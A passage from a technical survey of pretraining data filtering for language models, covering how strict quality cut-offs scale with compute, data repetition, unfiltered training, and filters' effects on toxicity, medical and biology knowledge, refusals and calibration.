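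The largest runs in the grid took about 6 × 10^21 operations, so only the first row of the table lies within the tested range. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best cut-off in their own search, and they attribute the difference to this extrapolation. But the two results conflict less than they seem to. The largest set-up that Nait Saada and colleagues list, 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, comes to about 9 × 10^20 operations. In that range, the top 3% was still the best of the four cut-offs with Nemotron-CC, and the formulas predict a change of only a few percentage points, which noise could easily hide.

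Training a model for longer without making it larger has a weaker effect. At a fixed size of 6.6 billion parameters, the best percentage of data to keep grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.13, so training on ten times as many tokens would raise it by only about a third. The best percentage seems to rise mostly because models get larger, and Mizrahi and colleagues think larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text.

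### Repeating a strict selection

BETR's formulas don't account for running out of text. In BETR's experiments, the best split of computation used 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter. At 10^25 operations, that means about 4.3 trillion tokens, and the top 19% of RefinedWeb's 24 trillion holds just enough, at 4.6 trillion. At 10^26 operations, a model would need about 13.5 trillion tokens, but the formula's cut-off of 26% leaves only 6.3 trillion. In practice the shortage would come sooner, because RefinedWeb contains many near-duplicates and developers usually train for longer than the best split suggests.

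The developer can then either loosen the filter or repeat the text. A common formula for the value of repetition, which Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, take from earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is

effective tokens = U × (1 + R × (1 − exp(−(n − 1)/R)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, n is the number of passes over them, and R is a fitted constant. If R is 10, four passes are worth 3.6 passes over fresh text, ten are worth 6.9, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 11. Under these assumptions, ten passes over the best tenth of a pool beat one pass over the whole pool if the selected text is at least 1.44 times as valuable per token.

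In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by training models. DCLM's classifier keeps the top 10% of documents in RefinedWeb, so they trained for either ten epochs on DCLM text or one epoch on RefinedWeb, with the same total number of tokens. Ten epochs of DCLM gave better average results on the 22 CORE tasks at several compute budgets. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations.

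The result depended on a change in the training recipe. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which discourages it from memorising its training text. The best setting rose with the number of epochs:

| Epochs of DCLM text | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

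Even with the best setting, training the largest models for ten epochs lowered their CORE scores by 2.7 points compared with one epoch of fresh DCLM text. The strict filter won because its text was good enough to make up for that loss. A developer who kept the standard weight decay would have lost another 3.4 points and might have blamed the filter.

The comparison used only one epoch of RefinedWeb, although a developer could repeat that set too. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than computation, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would probably beat many epochs of DCLM. They also found that the strict set could usefully be repeated fewer times when the model was large for its number of training tokens.

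### Repeating single documents

The number of copies can also vary from one document to the next, as in Olmo 3, which repeats its best pages up to seven times. Fang and colleagues tested this on models with 7 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, after noticing that DCLM's dataset already contains many near-copies and that heavily copied documents tend to be better. A plain random sample, which favours heavily copied documents, gave a CORE score of 44.4, and removing near-copies before sampling lowered the score to 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven gave 45.8, even though this discarded more than 96% of the documents. Training on the near-copies themselves was harmful, and a sample that kept whole groups of them together scored only 34.1.

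The group then used each document's quality to decide how many copies to include. They tried this with DCLM's full pool of 3.8 trillion tokens and with a 280-billion-token sample in which near-copies left much less distinct text.

| Rule | CORE, large supply | CORE, small supply |
|---|---|---|
| As many different good documents as possible | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Four or five copies of each of the very best | 44.6 | 40.4 |
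| More copies for better documents, up to four or five | 46.0 | 41.2 |

No documents had to be repeated when the supply was large. With the small supply, even the first rule had to show the model each document about three times, and giving better documents more copies did slightly better, by 0.8 points. That lead comes from single runs, so it is weak evidence for any particular rule.

### How much repetition is too much?

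*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two mixtures on models with 850 million parameters. One repeated the top 5% of web text about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The models did equally well early in training, so a short test would have missed the difference, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse.

The best amount of repetition can still be high. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for how much a model learns from text of each quality level as it repeats, and used it to search for the best mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The resulting mixture took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of the pool and 49% from the next 15%. Since the model trained on as many tokens as the pool contained, it saw the best text 10 times and the next band about 3 times, and nearly everything else was left out. This mixture beat the four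 others they tried.

Sedova and colleagues varied strictness and repetition together, using models with 101 million parameters. They mixed high-scoring text with unfiltered text and measured how well the models predicted the reference set of DCLM's classifier. Text from the 95th to the 99th percentile worked best for the first 5 billion training tokens, and then text from the 90th to the 99th worked better. With five times as much text in each band, the stricter band stayed ahead until about 14 billion tokens.

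After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 for the wider band and 2.80 for the top 1%. But the top 1% held only 26 million tokens and made up at least a tenth of the training in every mixture tested, so it appeared more than 100 times. A smaller share might have narrowed the gap. In the group's experiments with scarce text in German and other languages, models gained from up to 15 or 20 repetitions because the rest of the mixture kept supplying fresh text.

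### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset is best with unlimited compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models on each until further training stopped helping or they reached the limit of their compute budget.

| Filter | What it requires | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | At least two very common English words | 50.4% |
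| Repetition | Few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM | RefinedWeb's rules, no duplicates, a high quality score | 2.1% |

At 15 million parameters, the first four filters stayed ahead of the raw sample until training ended. At 330 million parameters and above, the raw sample eventually overtook them, and it did so sooner with larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample reached the lowest loss overall. The tests measured how well the models predicted C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles, all much cleaner than the raw sample. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

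The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, so the group also tested it with 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The raw sample still gave better results with enough training.

To test how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added strings of random-letter words to the raw sample, or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model. But the shuffled pages improved the results of a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "Paris" and "France" are related. The random strings contain no such information, and the harm they did shrank as models grew.

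The group's explanation is that a large model can handle junk separately from good text, while a small model has to use the same limited capacity for both. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn k unrelated tasks but can represent only r independent patterns. Its extra error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_k

where each σ² is the error from leaving one pattern out, in order from the largest to the smallest. If r is at least k, the sum is zero and the tasks don't interfere with each other.

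### How far away is unfiltered training?

As the pool grows, raw text needs much more training to beat filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one epoch to beat the best result from RefinedWeb's filter with a 670-million-token pool, three epochs with a 2-billion-token pool, and ten with a 10-billion-token pool. The pool grew 15-fold, while the number of training tokens needed grew about 150-fold. An 80-million-parameter model never beat the filter's best result with the largest pool.

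Mohri and colleagues project from runs with up to 7 billion parameters that, for a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, raw text would beat RefinedWeb's filter at about 10^30 operations. They put the largest training runs in 2025 at around 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. Two methods of projection both give about 10^30 operations, but for very different runs. One assumes four epochs, which implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and over 40 epochs. Both extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large.

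Training time may also be an obstacle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated text works best with smaller batches of text between parameter updates, which makes a run harder to speed up by adding processors. The paper extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters could need more than 20 years to learn nearly all it can from 10 trillion distinct tokens.

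Mohri and colleagues say that filtering will remain important while computation is limited. They also note that they tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, whereas many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Two other limitations they list are that they gave every document equal weight and did no post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The equal weighting matters most for the choice between top-k selection and wider sampling. The experiments show that discarding text can hurt a large model, but a developer could keep the whole pool and still train on the best pages more often.

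### False text is different from noise

A model can learn to set random strings apart from ordinary writing, but a well-written page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France looks just like a correct one. Mohri and colleagues expect enough text of this kind to do harm whatever the model's size. They describe when a filter would help with a simple formula. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, t the fraction of that text the filter keeps, and f the fraction of wrong text it keeps. The improvement in the model's loss is then

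−log( p + (1 − p) × f / t )

which is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text than of the right text.

To see how common wrong text is, the group searched Common Crawl for rare keywords from MMLU questions and used GPT-5 mini to check whether each matching document supported or contradicted the correct answer.

| MMLU subject | Documents in support | Documents against | Related, but neither |
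|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 |

The figures are averages. In medical genetics, 92% of the documents that took a side were right. A filter that kept 10% of the right documents and 5% of the wrong ones would raise that share to 96%, and reversing the two rates would lower it to 86%. A filter that judges only style might well keep equal fractions of both, which would leave the share at 92%.

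The check is small and covers subjects about which few people write false pages, such as rare terms in genetics. It supports the claim that most discarded text on specialist subjects is harmless, but provides little evidence about subjects on which people often publish falsehoods, such as diets, vaccines and elections.

### How the results fit together

BETR's formulas describe a developer who has more good text than the model can use. Fang and colleagues describe one who has to repeat the best text about ten times, and Mohri and colleagues describe one who has used up all the available text. Much of this evidence falls into order when ranked by the number of distinct tokens in the filtered set per model parameter. Two experiments from earlier sections, QuaDMix and the language model judge of Sachdeva and colleagues, also fit this pattern.

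| Experiment | Parameters | Filtered text (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaDMix | 530 million | 30 billion | 57 | Strict filter |
| Sachdeva's judge | 800 million | 18 billion | 23 | Strict filter |
| Fang, ten epochs | 12.6 billion | 25 billion | 2 | Strict filter, with more weight decay |
| Mohri, 10-billion-token pool | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 | Raw text, after about 10 epochs |
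| Mohri, 670-million-token pool | 1 billion | 87 million | 0.09 | Raw text, after about 1 epoch |

Strict filters won when they left plenty of text for the size of the model, even when training ran for 17 or 30 epochs. As the filtered text per parameter fell, their advantage shrank and then reversed. This pattern is only a rough guide because the experiments differ in other ways. The first three compared benchmark results and started from partly cleaned text. The last two compared loss and started from the raw crawl, and their filter was a set of cleaning rules, not a quality score. Strict filters often look better on benchmarks than on loss, which alone could explain part of the reversal.

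### What this means for filters tuned on small models

Developers usually choose a cut-off by training small models, then apply it to a much larger run. Penedo and colleagues' standard test for FineWeb took about 3 × 10^20 operations. Under BETR's formula for RefinedWeb, the best share of text to keep is about 4% at that scale and 33% at 5 × 10^26 operations. Under its formula for Nemotron-CC, the share reaches 100% well before that. Neither formula is reliable so far beyond the tested range, but both imply that a cut-off chosen on small models will be too strict for large ones. Beam's developers saw the same trend with their own classifier.

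Small tests also hide the harm from repetition, the problem that led Beam's developers to shrink the pool for their test models. Randomly sampling the web hides more of it, because most near-copies of a page fall outside the sample. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of the documents in a small version of DCLM's dataset and 83% in a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl.

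Liu and colleagues found that ordinary curves fitted to small runs, with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, predicted lower losses than larger models reached when the data repeated. Their formula, which accounts for quality and repetition, had an average prediction error of 0.15% for runs of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests a simpler method for collections such as code, mathematics and Wikipedia, which is to test different numbers of repetitions on a small model with the same number of training tokens per parameter as the large one. In its experiments, the best number hardly changed with the amount of distinct text. Sedova and colleagues, however, found that smaller collections needed more repetitions, so a developer who follows this method should also scale down the small model's collection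 in proportion.

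## How does the choice of filter affect a model's behaviour and reliability?

Two filters that lead to the same average benchmark accuracy can produce models that behave differently. For example, one model may write more abusive text or answer fewer medical questions correctly. Researchers have measured some of these effects in trained models, but have only inferred others from the text that a filter removes. These inferences call for caution, because a filter's effect on a model can be the opposite of what researchers would expect from the data.

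### Quality filters and toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, the cleaned web dataset. Their quality filter used a classifier Google built for its PaLM models, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the reference set. Their toxicity filter used Perspective API, a service that rates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats, profanity or attacks on a group.

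They tested how well each model answered questions and recognised toxic text after brief extra training on each task. They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text when prompted, using Perspective API to identify it. The figures are percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
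| Toxicity, mild | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity, medium | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Reversed: least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Reversed: best-scored text removed | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

The strict toxicity filter halved toxic output, but the model became worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less training data. The drop in toxic output may be overstated, because the same service was used to filter the training text and to score the model's output. Any kind of abuse it misses would go undetected at both stages.

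Quality filtering raised accuracy but did not make the models less toxic. Whether it made them more toxic is less certain. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4, with toxicity scores of 3.9 and 3.4 on prompts about gender, race and religion. Against the 3.9 baseline, the strict quality filter would have raised toxic output by about 4%, less than half the reported increase. Removing the best-scored text also appeared to raise toxic output, which again suggests that the 3.4 baseline was low by chance.

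A quality filter can leave toxic text in the training data. In the two collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than other documents. Books partly explain this, since they are well edited but contain plenty of swearing and sex. When the group left books out of the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, toxic output fell by 6.2% and accuracy on questions fell by 2.7%.

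Quality scores can be a poor guide to how filtering will affect a model's accuracy on a subject. The mild filter raised accuracy on biomedical and academic questions by about 6%, compared with about 1% for questions based on Wikipedia, even though biomedical and academic papers in the Pile had low quality scores. Accuracy on questions about books fell by 2.2% with the mild filter and 6.7% with the strict one, although books were in the reference set. Neither comparison is exact, because the books category contains only one test and the low scores are for papers in the Pile rather than web pages in C4.

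### Why some toxic text can help later

Developers rarely release a model before post-training, so a filter's effect on the finished model is what matters, and this may differ from its effect on the raw one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind DCLM, tested this for toxicity in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models on each mixture.

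Their explanation for why toxic text might help concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over all j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

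where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that "toxic" and "informal" have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model's activations one unit away from "toxic" then also moves them 0.8 units away from "informal", and the model loses some of its ability to handle casual speech. A concept with less overlap is easier to suppress without side effects.

The group first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as they added more examples of it. They also trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of the 1-billion-parameter models. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the one trained only on C4. More importantly for later control,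 the 4chan model had more components from which a classifier could detect toxicity with high accuracy.

They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model writes. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that test for toxic output. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much a treatment reduces general ability. Lower is better in every column.

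| Pretraining data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
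| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. After DPO, it is much less toxic than the C4 model, at almost the same loss. Steering gives more mixed results. Between treatments that raise loss by about the same amount, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers showed little benefit, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the C4 model.

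With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the steered C4 model. The 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang and conversational style, so toxicity may not be the only reason they helped. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right proportion by experiment. A result from models of this size doesn't justify adding abusive text to a large training run, but it does show that testing only the raw model can lead developers to choose the wrong filter.

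### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Some developers filter text to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured that knowledge with questions on topics, such as virus genetics, that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones.

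The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for keywords that a language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and went straight into the training set. A classifier then estimated the probability that each remaining document contained the unwanted knowledge. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more keywords. Even the full two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

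The group applied the filters both to the main training data and to the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text. For the biology questions, they either showed the model all four options together or presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% with either method.

| Filter on main data | Filter on last stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Four general tests |
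|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, all three filters lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing. The apparent improvement in general ability comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. One filtered model gained 7 points on it. Without LAMBADA, the two models whose filters included the classifier score within 0.2 points of the unfiltered model. The model filtered only by keywords scores 0.8 points lower than the unfiltered model and lost 1.7 points on MMLU, probably because keywords alone remove some useful text that the classifier would have kept.

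The missing knowledge was hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, and these models still resisted relearning it better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models could use the information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This kind of filter therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web.

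### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filtering with filtering individual tokens. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

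To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features and describes each one in words. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covers a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the full dataset.

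The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, a blank marker replaces each token, so the model never sees the original.

The document filter flagged 18% of pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. If pages are about equally long, the non-medical text it removed made up 9% of the training data. By the token classifier's count, about 77% of pages contained medical tokens, so more than half of all pages contained some and still passed the document filter. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical ability.

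At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could have matched the token-removal model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

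The filtered models gave false answers to medical questions without indicating that they lacked the information. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 4°C. One of the token-filtered models listed bullying and social media as causes of botulism. These are a few examples from small models, but they show that any filter that removes a subject risks leaving a model that answers questions about it fluently but without the facts.

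A developer who filters medical text out of the training data would want the model to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

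This seems to conflict with the results on toxicity, where models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the tasks differ. A model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in hurtful ways. Consistent with this, their token-filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge, which depends on precise facts in a small share of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. Both explanations fit the evidence so far, but neither group tested its explanation by removing knowledge and toxicity from the same training data.

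### Rare facts, dialects and unfamiliar text

In the experiments on medicine and weapons, researchers tried to remove a subject completely. An ordinary quality filter accidentally removes some of the text on certain subjects, and the evidence on how this affects a model is much patchier.

Longpre and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect on specialist knowledge. They removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest. Removing biomedical papers lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 5.8%, but removing general web pages lowered it by nearly as much, 4.6%. Accuracy on academic questions fell by 5.9% without the web pages but didn't fall without academic papers. General web text evidently contains a lot of specialist knowledge, so a developer can't protect a model's knowledge of a subject just by adding a collection of papers on it.

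For rare facts, simple arithmetic suggests where the danger lies. If a fact appears on n pages and a filter keeps each page with probability r, the chance that the fact disappears from the training data is

(1 − r)^n

A fact might appear on 50 pages of a kind that top-k selection keeps 1% of the time and score-range sampling keeps 6% of the time, as in the AboutMe audit's figures for some groups. If the filter treats the pages independently, top-k selection would lose the fact entirely 61% of the time, and sampling would lose it 5% of the time. This is an inference about the data. The real numbers will differ because similar pages tend to pass or fail together, and a model usually needs to see a fact more than once to learn it.

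In 2021, Albert Xu's and Johannes Welbl's groups, both cited by Longpre and colleagues, found that methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, can make models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities. A quality filter could do the same if it gives low scores to a dialect, but the retention-rate audits described earlier only show which text is missing, not how the model performs without it. Longpre and colleagues' own models used only English data, and the German and Arabic experiments in earlier sections measured average accuracy, which can hide the loss of regional vocabulary or local facts.

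The effect of quality filtering on robustness depends on whether the test text is unfamiliar in content or in style. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering raised accuracy by 4% to 7% on questions that researchers had edited by hand to make them harder, while removing the best-scored text lowered it by 6%. These questions come from standard reading tests, so their content is unfamiliar but their style is not. The result can reverse with informal text. For example, the FineWeb-Edu model predicted Reddit and Twitter text worse than the FineWeb model did.

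Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives its answers a probability of 80% on average but only 60% are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The experiments in this section tested accuracy, loss, toxicity and refusals, so they can't show whether filtering changes calibration, but the botulism answer is a reason to check.

### Why a quality score can't replace a check for truth or harm

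A wider score range keeps more subjects and styles, but it also admits pages that a strict filter would have removed, and some of those are false or harmful. How much this matters depends on where the bad text sits in the ranking. Let w(s) be the share of the selected text that has score s, and h(s) the share of text at that score that is harmful. Then

harmful share of the training data = Σ w(s) × h(s)

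If harmful text is equally common at every score, the weights make no difference and the harmful share is always h. A developer can then widen or narrow the score range without changing that share.

Sampling from a wider range of quality scores seems unlikely to add much toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between documents with high and low scores. However, high-scoring pages in C4 contained fewer email addresses, postal addresses and phone numbers, so a wider range would let in more of this private information. Other classifiers may give different results.

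Dangerous knowledge may even be more common at the top of the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues started from the DCLM dataset, which had already passed a strict quality filter, and about 8% of its documents still contained two or more of their keywords. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb. A filter that favours educational pages can therefore concentrate specialist knowledge, whether the speciality is safe or dangerous.

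False text is the hardest case, because a confident falsehood in encyclopedic prose can score well and, as Mohri and colleagues warn, could harm even models that tolerate junk. Its effects are also hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite thousands of biology papers to contain errors, then mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping to suppress dangerous knowledge further. This brought no clear benefit, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological terms, which helped them guess.

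A developer who wants a wide range of text therefore needs separate filters for harm and falsehood, and should run them on high-scoring pages as well as low-scoring ones. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a two-stage filter for a well-defined hazard can take little compute. Falsehood is harder to filter, because a classifier given only the page has nothing to check the page's claims against.

### Tests to run before a large training run

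A developer needs to know how much results vary by chance before blaming a filter for a side effect. The two different results for unfiltered C4 show why one baseline model is not enough. Any filter reduces the supply of text, so it also helps to train a comparison model on data with the same amount of text removed at random. The crawl dates should match too, because Longpre and colleagues found that each year between the training data and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even after fine-tuning on recent examples.

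Small models often do too badly on specialist questions to show differences between filters. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from medical exams with models below 1.8 billion parameters, but they could compare filters at 61 million by measuring loss on medical text. The same approach would work for dialects, languages and informal writing if the developer set aside text from each group before filtering and compared the loss on each. The developer should do this at several model sizes, because the effect of removing a subject can grow with scale.

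Multiple-choice tests need checking for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version of their biology test, and they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. To measure toxicity, the developer should use a different classifier from the one in the filter, and test the model again after post-training.

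For calibration, one common measure sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The developer should calculate this separately for subjects that the filter cuts heavily, because good calibration on common subjects could hide overconfidence on rare ones. Open-ended questions on the same subjects would show whether the model declines or invents an answer.

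A filter that removes too much of a useful subject may be easier to correct than one that lets dangerous knowledge through early in training. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they filtered from the start. They think a developer could restore missing knowledge at reasonable cost by training on the removed text later.
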